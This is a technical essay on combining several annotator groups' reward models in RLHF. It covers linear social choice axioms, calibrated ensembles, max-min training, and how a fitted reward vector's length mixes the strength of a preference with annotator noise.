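Voting also requires scoring every batch with every group's model. If the groups share a feature network, this takes one extra dot product per group and response, but separate networks require a full forward pass for each group. Voting also lacks a single rule that people can inspect. A fixed vector shows how much plainness makes up for a unit of detail, but under Borda or PSB this trade-off depends on the batch, and the same two responses can swap ranks from one batch to the next. It is also unclear what reward to give a single response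 during training, because its rank depends on the responses we compare it with.

### Linear social choice

A compromise is to use the groups' rankings to choose one linear reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this problem linear social choice. Each voter ranks a set of responses according to a linear reward, and the collective ranking must also come from a linear reward. They focus on two axioms:

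- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear reward ranks every pair the way a majority of voters does, the collective ranking is that one.

Fitting one linear reward to everyone's comparisons can violate both axioms, even when every voter gives a complete ranking. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

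A simplified version of their counterexample shows how a pooled fit can contradict every annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators have reward weights (1, 2) on detail and plainness, and 40% have (−1, 0). They compare three responses with features (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0), and answer without error. The majority ranks the responses in this order and the minority in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. The first two responses differ by one unit of detail, so the weight on detail is 0.27. The second and third differ by one unit of each feature and also by 0.27 in reward, so the weight on plainness is zero.

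A fourth response, with features (0, 1), scores 2 with the majority and 0 with the minority, while the third response scores 1 and −1. Everyone prefers the fourth response, but the fitted reward ranks it below the third because it has less detail and the fitted reward gives plainness no weight. Ge and colleagues produce the same failure within the training data by adding a near-copy of each response. Comparisons between near-copies hardly affect the loss, so the fit barely changes. Their published proof contains an incorrect vector, but the result holds once the vector is corrected, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026).

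This argument counts against pooled fits but not against the three ways of averaging separately fitted vectors, because all three respect unanimous preferences.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the eligible response with the highest Copeland score. A response is eligible only if some linear reward ranks it in that position while keeping the earlier positions and respecting every unanimous preference. Each eligibility check is a small linear program, and ranking m responses takes on the order of m² checks.

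The rule uses only majorities and unanimous preferences, so it needs no common scale, but it does little for minorities. When group A makes up 60% of the population, the majority shares A's preference on every pair. Because a linear reward can produce A's ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires that ranking, and B agrees with it on a third of pairs, as under the spherical median. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also doubt that this axiom is always desirable, because the required direction jumps from one group's to the other's when a group's share passes 50%.

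They study whether a pooled fit can satisfy the axioms if the reward model or the data changes. Their voters are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the mathematics is the same for annotator groups. A more flexible reward model isn't enough. They construct cases where Pareto optimality fails for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters.

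Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons satisfies Pareto optimality if the feature differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Uniform directions alone are not enough, because longer differences can have more influence on the loss. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to even out the directions.

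In this ideal case, the Bradley–Terry fit points along the normalised mean, as it does with Gaussian features when every group chooses decisively. Pareto optimality therefore holds, but majority consistency still fails because the normalised mean of A and B lies at 41° and the majority's direction is 0°. The result also depends on the units of the features, because they determine what counts as uniform.

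Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and enforce the axioms directly. A linear reward cannot produce every ranking, so they add a separate correction to each response's reward and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of them. Only the linear part can be used on new responses, which have no correction, so a second program also penalises the linear part for each violation. On a data set of human deliberation, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit.

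### Pairwise-calibrated ensembles

A developer can keep several weighted reward models instead of producing one ranking. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses x and y, the total weight of the models that prefer x to y equals the share of annotators who do. If everyone within each group has the same ranking, keeping group A's model with weight 0.6 and group B's with weight 0.4 achieves this exactly. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the lengths of the parameter vectors have no effect.

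The method does not need records of which annotator gave which answer, but it needs several annotators per pair to estimate the shares. These shares do not identify the underlying groups. If half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. An ensemble fitted to the first population could therefore learn the second population's rankings, in which b is the favourite of half the annotators instead of everyone's second choice.

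Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known shares, but a small ensemble can be nearly calibrated. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward models equally. If a share p of the population prefers x to y, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues instead add models one at a time, fitting each to the remaining calibration error. In their experiments, the ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single reward.

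They also show that it is possible to remove models that disagree with the population unusually often while limiting the loss of calibration. This may exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude a minority. If 10% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair, their model disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's model. A cutoff at three times the lowest achievable disagreement, here 30%, would remove the minority's model.

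The developer trains one language model on each reward. The system can show users the answers from all the models, combine them into one answer, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. With random choice, group A gets its preferred behaviour in 60% of conversations and the opposed group B in 40%. Unlike the angular mean, this method doesn't use an irrelevant feature. The length of each reward still affects how strongly training changes the corresponding model, but the developer can adjust that strength separately for each model. The developer must maintain several trained models, and answers may vary from one request to the next.

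### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training also keeps the groups' reward models separate, but uses them to train one language model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, build on a version that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It looks for the language model π that maximises

min over groups g of E[r_g(response)] − β·KL(π, π₀),

where the expectation is over prompts and π's responses, and KL measures how far π has moved from the original model π₀. Here a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving away. The penalty is the same for every group, so the worst-off group is the one with the lowest average reward.

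Max-min, which selects the model with the highest reward for its worst-off group, requires rewards that are comparable across groups. Suppose a model gives group A an average reward of 4 and group B an average of 6, so A is worst off. Halving B's reward vector doesn't change B's rankings, but it lowers B's average to 3 and makes B worst off. It can also change which model is selected. If a second model gives A 8 and B 5, max-min selects the second model before the halving, because its lower reward is 5 rather than 4. After the halving, it selects the first, whose lower reward is 3 rather than 2.5.

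The zero point also matters, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which option max-min selects, as in Shirali and colleagues' argument for averaging. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine this constant, and say that assuming linear rewards makes the groups comparable. But a linear reward is zero where all the features are zero, which is often an arbitrary point. For example, scoring plainness from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9 adds 0.87 to all of B's rewards and nothing to A's.

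A method that protects small groups must first estimate their rewards, which is hard with few comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues learn features from everyone's data and fit only a few weights per group. In a film-review task where the minority supplied 1% of the data, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training on the true rewards. On maths problems, shared features raised the minority's scores when it supplied 10% of the data or less, but lowered them slightly at 15% and 20%.

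Maximising the lowest agreement with any group, instead of the lowest reward, avoids the need for comparable rewards. In the original example, with A at 0° and B at 120°, this gives a direction of 60°, which agrees with each group on two thirds of pairs, whatever the lengths of their vectors. But this method also ignores population shares, so the direction would still be 60° if B made up 1% of annotators.

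## What the length of a fitted reward vector measures

When group B's vector grows from length 1/3 to 3, the raw average turns by 78°. That is reasonable if B's members care nine times as much about the responses, but not if they merely read them more carefully. We cannot tell which is true using only the annotators' choices.

### Utility divided by noise

Let w be the vector of an annotator's actual utilities, and let s be the spread of the random error that the annotator makes in judging each response. For two responses with feature difference d, the probability of choosing the first is

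σ(w·d / s).

Fitting a reward vector to these choices therefore gives θ = w/s. Doubling both w and s leaves θ and every choice probability unchanged, so more comparisons cannot separate w from s. If B's vector has length 3 and A's has length 1, B's members may have three times the utility at stake and the same noise, the same utility and a third of the noise, or six times the utility and twice the noise.

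The Bradley–Terry model sets the noise scale s to 1. For a single group this is only a choice of unit, but for several groups it assumes they are all equally noisy. If their noise differs, the raw average of their fitted vectors weights each group's utilities by its population share divided by its noise. Suppose A and B care equally and B is a third as noisy. The average of their utilities points at 41°, but the raw average of their fitted vectors points at 90°.

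The noise includes both carelessness and preferences that the features don't measure. If an annotator cares about humour and no feature measures it, the model treats the effect of humour on their choices as random, which shortens the fitted vector. A group whose concerns the features describe badly will therefore seem not to care much.

### Other things that change the length

Random clicking has a similar effect. Suppose annotators have a reward vector of length 3 but answer a fifth of the comparisons at random. They then choose the better of two responses one unit apart 86% of the time instead of 95%, and 86% corresponds to a length of 1.8.

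Inconsistency can also change the vector's direction. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Unbiased noise would mostly have cancelled out, so these annotators either erred in a particular direction or had different views. The paper also warns that consistency doesn't prove an answer is valid. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and may get a long vector, but is answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

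Most software applies regularisation, a penalty on long vectors that shortens the fitted vector more when there are few data. Suppose a group chooses the better response in 73% of pairs that are one unit apart, so its length should be 1. With a penalty of five times the squared length, the fitted length is 0.31 after 20 comparisons, 0.80 after 200 and 0.98 after 2,000. A small group with few comparisons therefore has less influence on the raw average both because its population share is small and because its vector is shortened. Without a penalty, the fitted length can be infinite, as with the Moral Machine voters. This can happen when someone picks the better response in every comparison, and a person with a true length of 1 has a 21% chance of doing so across five pairs that are one unit apart.

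Disagreement within a group also shortens its vector. Suppose 80% of a group prefer plain wording, with a reward difference of 3, and the other 20% prefer ornate wording equally strongly. Together they choose the plain response in 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 77% of comparisons. The fitted reward difference is therefore log(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. A unanimous group with much weaker preferences would produce the same data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the difference between rewards.

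Some shortening is appropriate, because opposing preferences partly cancel in a sum of utilities. The average reward difference in this group is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. But the fitted difference is even smaller, for the same reason that pooling groups in one fit compresses strong preferences.

The effect on group B can be large. Suppose all its members have vectors of length 3, but half point to one side of 120° and half to the other. If feature differences are independent standard normal variables, the formula for the pooled fit gives the following results. The last two columns give the direction of the raw average with group A, using either B's fitted vector or the true mean of its members' vectors.

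| Directions of B's members | Length of the fitted vector | Length of the members' mean | Raw average, fitted vector | Raw average, members' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 120° | 3.0 | 3.0 | 90° | 90° |
| half at 90°, half at 150° | 1.9 | 2.6 | 72° | 85° |
| half at 60°, half at 180° | 0.8 | 1.5 | 31° | 60° |

In the last row, B's members all have longer vectors than A's members, yet B's fitted vector is shorter than A's. A group's influence therefore depends on how the developer draws the group boundaries. Splitting B into its two halves and fitting each separately would restore the members' mean and move the raw average from 31° to 60°.

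### How econometricians met the problem

Economists who study choices between products or travel routes use the same kind of model. They often want to know whether two samples, such as a survey and a record of actual purchases, reveal the same preferences. Comparing the fitted weights directly can mislead, because the weights differ whenever the noise differs. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that allows for this. It uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the recorded choices:

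1. Fit a separate vector to each sample and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit a single vector to both samples, but multiply it by an extra number μ in the second sample. Choose the vector and μ together to maximise the log-likelihood.
3. Double the drop in log-likelihood between these two fits and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. With K features, the separate fits have 2K free numbers and the joint fit has K + 1, so the distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the drop is too large to be chance, conclude that the preferences differ, and stop.
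4. Otherwise, fit a single vector again with μ set to 1. If this causes a further drop that is too large for chance (now with one degree of freedom), conclude that the samples share their preferences up to a scale factor.

Suppose there are two features and the separate fits have a total log-likelihood of −1,200. If the joint fit reaches −1,201 with μ free and −1,215 with μ set to 1, the two test statistics are 2 and 28. The usual 5% threshold is 3.84 for both, so we don't reject shared preferences, but we do reject equal scales.

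The test is of limited use for combining reward vectors because it yields a ratio of scales only when the groups' vectors point the same way, and every average then points that way too, whatever the ratio. The test stops at the third step for A and B, whose vectors are 120° apart. It can still help a developer find groups similar enough to share one vector. Because μ is a ratio of utility to noise, interpreting it as a difference in noise requires assuming that people in both samples care equally.

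Later models let scale vary from person to person. In 2010 Denzil Fiebig, Michael Keane, Louviere and Nada Wasi proposed the generalised multinomial logit. In its simplest version, person i has the vector σ_i β, where β is common to everyone and σ_i is a positive random number with mean 1. All the vectors then point the same way and differ only in length. The full version adds a personal deviation in taste, η_i:

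θ_i = σ_i β + γ η_i + (1 − γ) σ_i η_i.

The number γ controls how much the deviation grows with the person's scale. The deviation grows in full proportion when γ is 0 and not at all when γ is 1.

Stephane Hess and John Rose objected in 2012 that such a model cannot separate scale from taste. Any θ_i can be split into a positive scale and a taste vector in infinitely many ways, so choices can at best show how the vectors θ_i vary across people. For example, two people might have vectors (1, 1) and (4, 2) on detail and plainness. If both have scale 1, the second person cares more about both features. If the second person instead has scale 4, their taste vector is (1, 0.5), so both people care equally about detail and the second cares less about plainness. Both splits give the same vectors and therefore the same choices.

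In the older mixed logit model, the weights vary randomly across people and the noise is the same for all. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that this model can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. Hess and Rose argue that a model with an extra scale term may fit better only because it allows a better-shaped distribution of weights. Hess and Train added in 2017 that a mixed logit with freely correlated weights already covers differences in scale, because a larger scale increases all of a person's weights together.

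*Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) shows the overlap in an applied model of crash risk in school zones. The variables that had seemed to explain differences in scale lost statistical significance once the other weights could vary too. Considerable unexplained variation in scale remained, but according to Hess and Rose's argument, its size depends on the form of the model.

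Economists can often avoid the problem by dividing a person's vector by their weight on price. The noise cancels, and the result is the amount of money the person would pay for each feature. This also puts people on a common scale, if we assume a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Annotators compare responses that have no price, and another feature may not work as a substitute. For instance, group A's vector can't be divided by its weight on plainness, because that weight is zero.

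### Treating length as rationality

One response is to make the separating assumption explicit. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give all annotators the same reward vector and let only their scale differ. An annotator with profile z (age, education, experience with language models and so on) prefers one response to another with probability

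σ(k(z) · θ·d),

where k(z) is the annotator's scale, which they call rationality. Since everyone has the same utilities by assumption, any difference in scale must come from noise.

Doubling θ and halving k(z) for everyone would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the model needs a further assumption. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore write k(z) as a known function plus a weighted sum of profile features, and estimate only the weights. The known function must not be zero everywhere. It fixes the unit, since multiplying k(z) by a constant would require changing the known function, which is fixed.

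They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had an estimated scale 0.283 above the baseline group's (confidence interval 0.277 to 0.289). Being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.203 to the estimate, and being unsure whether one had directly used them subtracted 0.079.

These narrow intervals account for sampling error but not for possible differences in what people want. When the model uses a shared reward vector, people with unusual tastes appear less rational. Suppose the shared vector is group A's, and group B's own vector has length 1. With Gaussian features, the best-fitting scale for B is −0.43. Liu, Lu and Sun describe scales of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but B's members are just as consistent as A's and have different preferences.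 The differences between age groups could likewise reflect how closely each group's tastes match the majority's.

Echenique and colleagues instead assume a common noise level and interpret the remaining differences as strength of preference. If two groups' reward vectors have the same direction but different lengths, this assumption implies that the group with the longer vector cares more, whereas the earlier assumption implies that it is more rational. Only stronger preferences are a reason to give the group more weight in a utilitarian average.

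### Anchors

Collecting another kind of answer is a better solution than an assumption, if the answers are reliable. Fang and colleagues model the utility of each response as normally distributed, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that the first response wins a comparison is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes nothing, which is the confounding of utility and noise again.

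They add two yes-or-no judgements about each response on its own: whether its utility exceeds a lower threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of yes answers, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

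For example, let the thresholds be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If annotators call a response acceptable in 84% of judgements and good in 50%, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If they call it acceptable in only 69% and good in 50%, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is again 0, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. More noise brings the two shares closer together.

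To compare groups with this method, a developer would ask each group both questions. But the groups' scales would be comparable only if "acceptable" and "good" marked the same levels of utility for both. A group with stricter standards for "good" would have its utilities measured in a larger unit. The standard deviation also combines each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people, unless each person judges the same response several times.

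Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better training results on four datasets with divided preferences. Their anchor labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, with thresholds set at fixed percentiles of the scores. The results support using anchors in training, but they do not show whether different groups of people use such thresholds in the same way.

### Response times

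People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people also use this to judge how strongly others feel, for instance in bargaining games. In the evidence-gathering model that Echenique and colleagues use, someone with threshold b and utility difference v takes an average time of

(b/v) · tanh(bv)

to decide. If b and v are both 1, the person picks the better option 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. Doubling the threshold and halving the utility difference leaves the 88% unchanged but quadruples the average time to 3.05. Time therefore separates two people whose choices look identical.

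Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from how rare very fast answers are, since a higher threshold makes them rarer. They then weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean utility difference. This works even if each anonymous annotator answers only once.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Their target was the average of the vectors fitted to each person's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate from response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a pooled fit. This is an error of about 4° instead of 6° or 7°. The experiment shows that response times help slightly in recovering the raw average. It can't show that the lengths of the vectors in that average measure how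 much people care, because those lengths come from choices alone.

Using response times still requires assuming that the randomness of the evidence is the same for everyone (the model sets it to 1). Choices and response times cannot test this assumption, because multiplying a person's threshold, utility difference and randomness by the same number changes neither. For text, much of the recorded time goes into reading, so without a correction, long responses and slow reading would make preferences look weak. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time spent on things other than deciding and for thresholds that differ between people. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, although they would be easy to collect.

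### A slope and an offset for each rater

When annotators give numerical ratings, how they use the rating scale also affects the length of the fitted vector. A person who uses only the range from 40 to 60 will have a vector one fifth as long as that of someone with the same preferences who uses the range from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with a stable identifier for each participant.

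Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses them to correct for individual rating habits. The method, whose name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts from one reward model trained on everyone's preferences. For each rater it then fits

rating = α × reward + β,

where the slope α says how many rating points the rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset β says how generous the rater is overall. Separate fits are unreliable for people with few ratings, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

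τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the variance of the estimation error. With Raj's estimates for PRISM, someone with six ratings keeps about 56% of their own offset, and someone with 144 ratings keeps about 97%.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings that the calibration had not used, and measured the root mean squared error in points on the 100-point scale.

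| Calibration | Error | Compared with a shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The 8.58% improvement has a 95% confidence interval of 7.59% to 9.42%. The improvement fell to 7.55% when the test used each person's latest ratings, and to 5.88% when it used whole conversations held out from calibration. On the held-out conversations, a rival method that learns typical user profiles did better, at 8.13%. PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat the shared calibration, and does worse with three.

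The share of response pairs that the model ordered correctly was 0.6834 with both the shared calibration and PEBS. This follows from the mathematics. For one rater, the difference between two calibrated scores is

(α r₁ + β) − (α r₂ + β) = α (r₁ − r₂).

The offset cancels, and a positive slope cannot change the sign. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and this did not affect the accuracy in the test. Calibration can still change a collective ranking, because summing scores across raters gives more weight to raters with steeper slopes.

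Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Offsets cancel in comparisons, so most of the improvement has no bearing on length, and the larger part of the differences that Raj found would not harm a raw average fitted to comparisons. He also found almost no link between these rating habits and six demographic traits. Only the link between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. If this holds elsewhere, individual rating habits should largely average out in groups defined by such traits.

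However, the slope depends on a rater's preferences as well as their use of the scale. A rater who uses the full scale but wants different things from the majority will have a slope near zero, because the shared reward predicts their ratings badly. Correcting that slope as if it reflected a rating habit would repeat the mistake of treating unusual tastes as irrationality.

*PEBS* is a single-author workshop paper, and some of its gains did not transfer to other base models. In a test on ratings of response coherence, the method reduced error by 42% with the language model Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. This test treated five quality attributes as raters, so it is weak evidence about human rating habits. Raj found gains on actual raters with all three reward models he tried, on PRISM and on a set of harm ratings.

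### Converting ratings to a common distribution

A slope and an offset can only stretch and shift a scale, so they cannot correct for someone who gives nearly everything a 9 or a 10 and saves low numbers for very bad items. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (Raban, 2024) allows any change of scale that preserves the order of a person's ratings.

The method builds a common scale by averaging the annotators' lowest ratings, then their next lowest, and so on. The result is the Wasserstein barycentre of the rating distributions, another Fréchet mean, whose distance measures how far ratings must move to turn one distribution into another. The method then replaces each rating with the value at the same rank on the common scale and averages the converted ratings for each response. Finally, it spreads these averages back out to match the common scale.

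Suppose two annotators rate three responses.

| Response | Ratings | Plain average | Converted ratings | Their average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| y | 3 and 10 | 6.5 | 6 and 10 | 8 | 10 |
| z | 10 and 8 | 9 | 10 and 5 | 7.5 | 6 |

The common scale is 5, 6 and 10. Response z has the highest plain average because the annotator who likes it spreads ratings widely, while the one who ranks it last still gives it an 8. After conversion, y ranks first. If both annotators had ranked the responses in the same order, the conversion would have left the averages unchanged.

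Raban proves that, under his model, the new estimate approaches an item's true quality as the number of raters grows, while the plain average may not. True quality here means a consensus score that each person's scale distorts. When people rate the same items without ties, only their rankings and the common scale affect the result. The method then resembles the Borda count, except that the steps between ranks are unequal and come from everyone's ratings combined. This removes differences in how people use numbers, but also real differences in how much they care. An annotator who finds all three responses almost equally good ends up with the same spread of scores as one who loves the best and can't stand the worst.

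## What is lost when length is discarded

Dividing a group's reward vector by its length loses nothing if the vector is only used to rank responses for that group, because the ranking depends only on the vector's direction. The same is true when a developer samples several responses and keeps the best. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used this method for its Llama 2 chat models, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Doubling every score would not have changed which answers were selected.

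The direction also preserves the relative sizes of a group's score differences. If the score gap between two medical answers is ten times the gap between two poems, it is still ten times as large after dividing by the length. This discards only one number per group, the length, but that number affects more than rankings.

### The strength of training

Standard training has the same objective as max-min training but with a single reward, E[r] − β·KL, where β is again the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If we multiply the reward by c, this becomes

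c·E[r] − β·KL = c·(E[r] − (β/c)·KL).

The factor c in front doesn't change which model is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty by c.

The best model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(response)·exp(r/β). Suppose two responses are one unit apart along a group's preference direction, and the original model produces them equally often. With β = 1, the trained model produces the better one 58%, 73% or 95% of the time when the reward vector has length 1/3, 1 or 3. The group would choose it at the same rates. β = 1 is therefore a natural default when the fitted length is kept, and a developer who discards the length must set the strength of training some other way.

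Developers often discard length anyway. For the reinforcement-learning stage of *Llama 2*, Meta rescaled the reward scores to a standard spread, partly to balance them against the KL penalty, so their original scale had no effect on the result. Meta set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and stopped training after 200 to 400 iterations.

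This worked because there was one combined score. Meta had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and used the safety score for risky prompts and for responses that looked unsafe. The rescaling came after this step, so it divided both kinds of score by the same number and couldn't correct any difference in spread between them.

A developer can also set the strength by fixing how far training may move the model. Suppose that, under the original model, responses are normally distributed along the merged direction with a standard deviation of 1. Training with a reward vector of length L moves their mean by L/β and produces a KL divergence of (L/β)²/2. A developer who allows a divergence of 2 therefore chooses β so that L/β = 2, and gets the same model whatever L is.

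The developer may want to train less strongly when the groups disagree. Using the weighted average of the preference directions does this if the developer doesn't rescale it to length one, because its length measures how much the groups agree. For groups A and B that length is 0.53, so at a given β the average moves the model 53% as far as it would if both groups had the same direction.

### How precisely a direction is known

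Length also affects how accurately we can estimate a direction. Suppose a group's true vector has length L, and its members compare n pairs whose feature differences d have independent standard normal entries. Estimation error parallel to the true vector changes only the fitted vector's length, while perpendicular error changes its direction.

In logistic regression, each comparison contributes σ′(θ·d)·dd′ to the information about θ, where σ′ is the slope of the choice curve and dd′ is the matrix of products of d's entries. In any direction perpendicular to θ, the entry of d has variance 1 and is independent of θ·d. The information per comparison is therefore w(L) = E[σ′(LZ)], the same weight that appeared in the formula for the pooled fit. With n comparisons, the sideways standard error is 1/√(n·w(L)), and dividing by the length of the vector converts it to an angle:

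standard error of the direction ≈ 1 / (L·√(n·w(L))) radians, in each perpendicular dimension.

For n = 1,000, this gives the following.

| Length L | w(L) | Sideways error | Error in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.064 | 18° |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.081 | 2.3° |

The sideways errors are similar, but an error of the same size turns a short vector much further than a long one. The group with the short vector would need about 61,000 comparisons for its direction to be estimated as precisely as the other group's. Errors also add up across dimensions, so with ten features the typical total error is about 7° for the long vector and 44° for the short one.

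Suppose these two groups are the same size and share one preference direction, differing only in how consistently they answer. The best estimate of that direction weights each group by its precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error. The next table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Error in each perpendicular dimension |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on the two directions | 9.2° |
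| Pooled fit | 3.4° |
| Raw average | 2.7° |
| Precision weights | 2.3° |

Equal weighting is much worse than ignoring the inconsistent group, which would give an error of 2.3°. About 65 comparisons from the consistent group would be as informative as the equally weighted average of all 2,000. The raw average does well because it gives the short vector little weight.

In the extreme case, a group's members click at random and have no preference direction, but with ten features and 1,000 comparisons their fitted vector will typically have a length of about 0.2. Including this vector in the raw average adds a little noise. Normalising stretches it to length one, which gives a meaningless direction the group's full share of influence. A developer should therefore check that a group's vector is longer than chance would produce before dividing by its length.

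Precision weights are a bad idea when the groups want different things. If A has length 2, B has length 0.2 and they are 120° apart, precision weighting puts the result within about 1° of A. Swapping the lengths puts it within about 1° of B. The more consistent group gets nearly everything it wants, and a group might get the same result just by answering more questions. The other group's direction is uncertain, but its members still have a claim to their share of influence.

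Shrinkage can handle both cases sensibly. It assumes that the groups' true directions are spread around a common direction with standard deviation τ, and moves each fitted direction towards the common one. As in PEBS, the weight on a group's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where V is the squared standard error of that estimate. On the sphere, one can apply shrinkage to the arrows from the common direction to each group's direction, which are given by the logarithm map. The common direction is an average of the groups' fitted directions, with weights proportional to 1/(τ² + V). For groups with standard errors of 2.3° and 18°, the weights are as follows.

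| | Groups nearly alike (τ = 2°) | Groups very different (τ = 40°) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent group's weight on its own direction | 42% | over 99% |
| Inconsistent group's weight on its own direction | 1% | 83% |
| Consistent group's weight in the common direction, relative to the other's | 36 times | 1.2 times |

Groups that are nearly alike end up with estimated directions close to a common one, which comes mostly from the better data, while groups that are very different mostly keep their own. The developer can then average the adjusted directions by population share, so that a group's consistency affects the estimate of its direction but not its weight in the average.

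Two or three groups are too few to estimate τ well. Shrinkage also makes small groups look less distinct than they are. A group with a vector of length 1 and only 20 comparisons has a standard error of 28°. If τ is 20°, about two thirds of its adjusted direction comes from the common one, which the larger groups mostly determine. With 2,000 comparisons, 98% would come from the group's own direction. Collecting more data from small groups is therefore better than relying on the correction.

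### What ignoring intensity costs

Suppose B's vector is three times as long as A's because B's members really care three times as much. The average utility vector then points at 90°, but the normalised mean points at 41°. If features are standard normal and the developer moves the model a fixed distance, the population's average gain is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the average utility vector. The normalised mean is 49° off, so it achieves 65% of the possible gain.

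Keeping length can lose just as much utility as discarding it. If both groups care equally and B's reward parameters are longer only because B is less noisy, averaging directions is the better rule, and averaging the raw parameters achieves 65% of the possible gain. Neither rule is safer, at least for someone who wants to maximise total utility.

A theorem from August 2025 appears to support keeping intensity. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm given only ordinal data, meaning labels of which of two responses to a prompt is better, can find a person's most preferred language model in every case.

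The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model is better on the first prompt, and the second model is better on the second. One person might think the first prompt matters more, while another might think the second does. They agree about which response to each prompt is better, so they provide identical labels, and any algorithm must select the same model for both people, even though it is the wrong model for one of them.

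In an example from the paper, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and the other improves the style of two answers. If the correction is worth 100 and the style improvements are worth 0.2 each, the first model is far better, but the second is preferred on two of the three prompts. How often annotators choose a response doesn't necessarily measure how much better it is, because almost everyone will prefer an answer without an error, whether the error is a dangerous medical one or an obvious spelling mistake.

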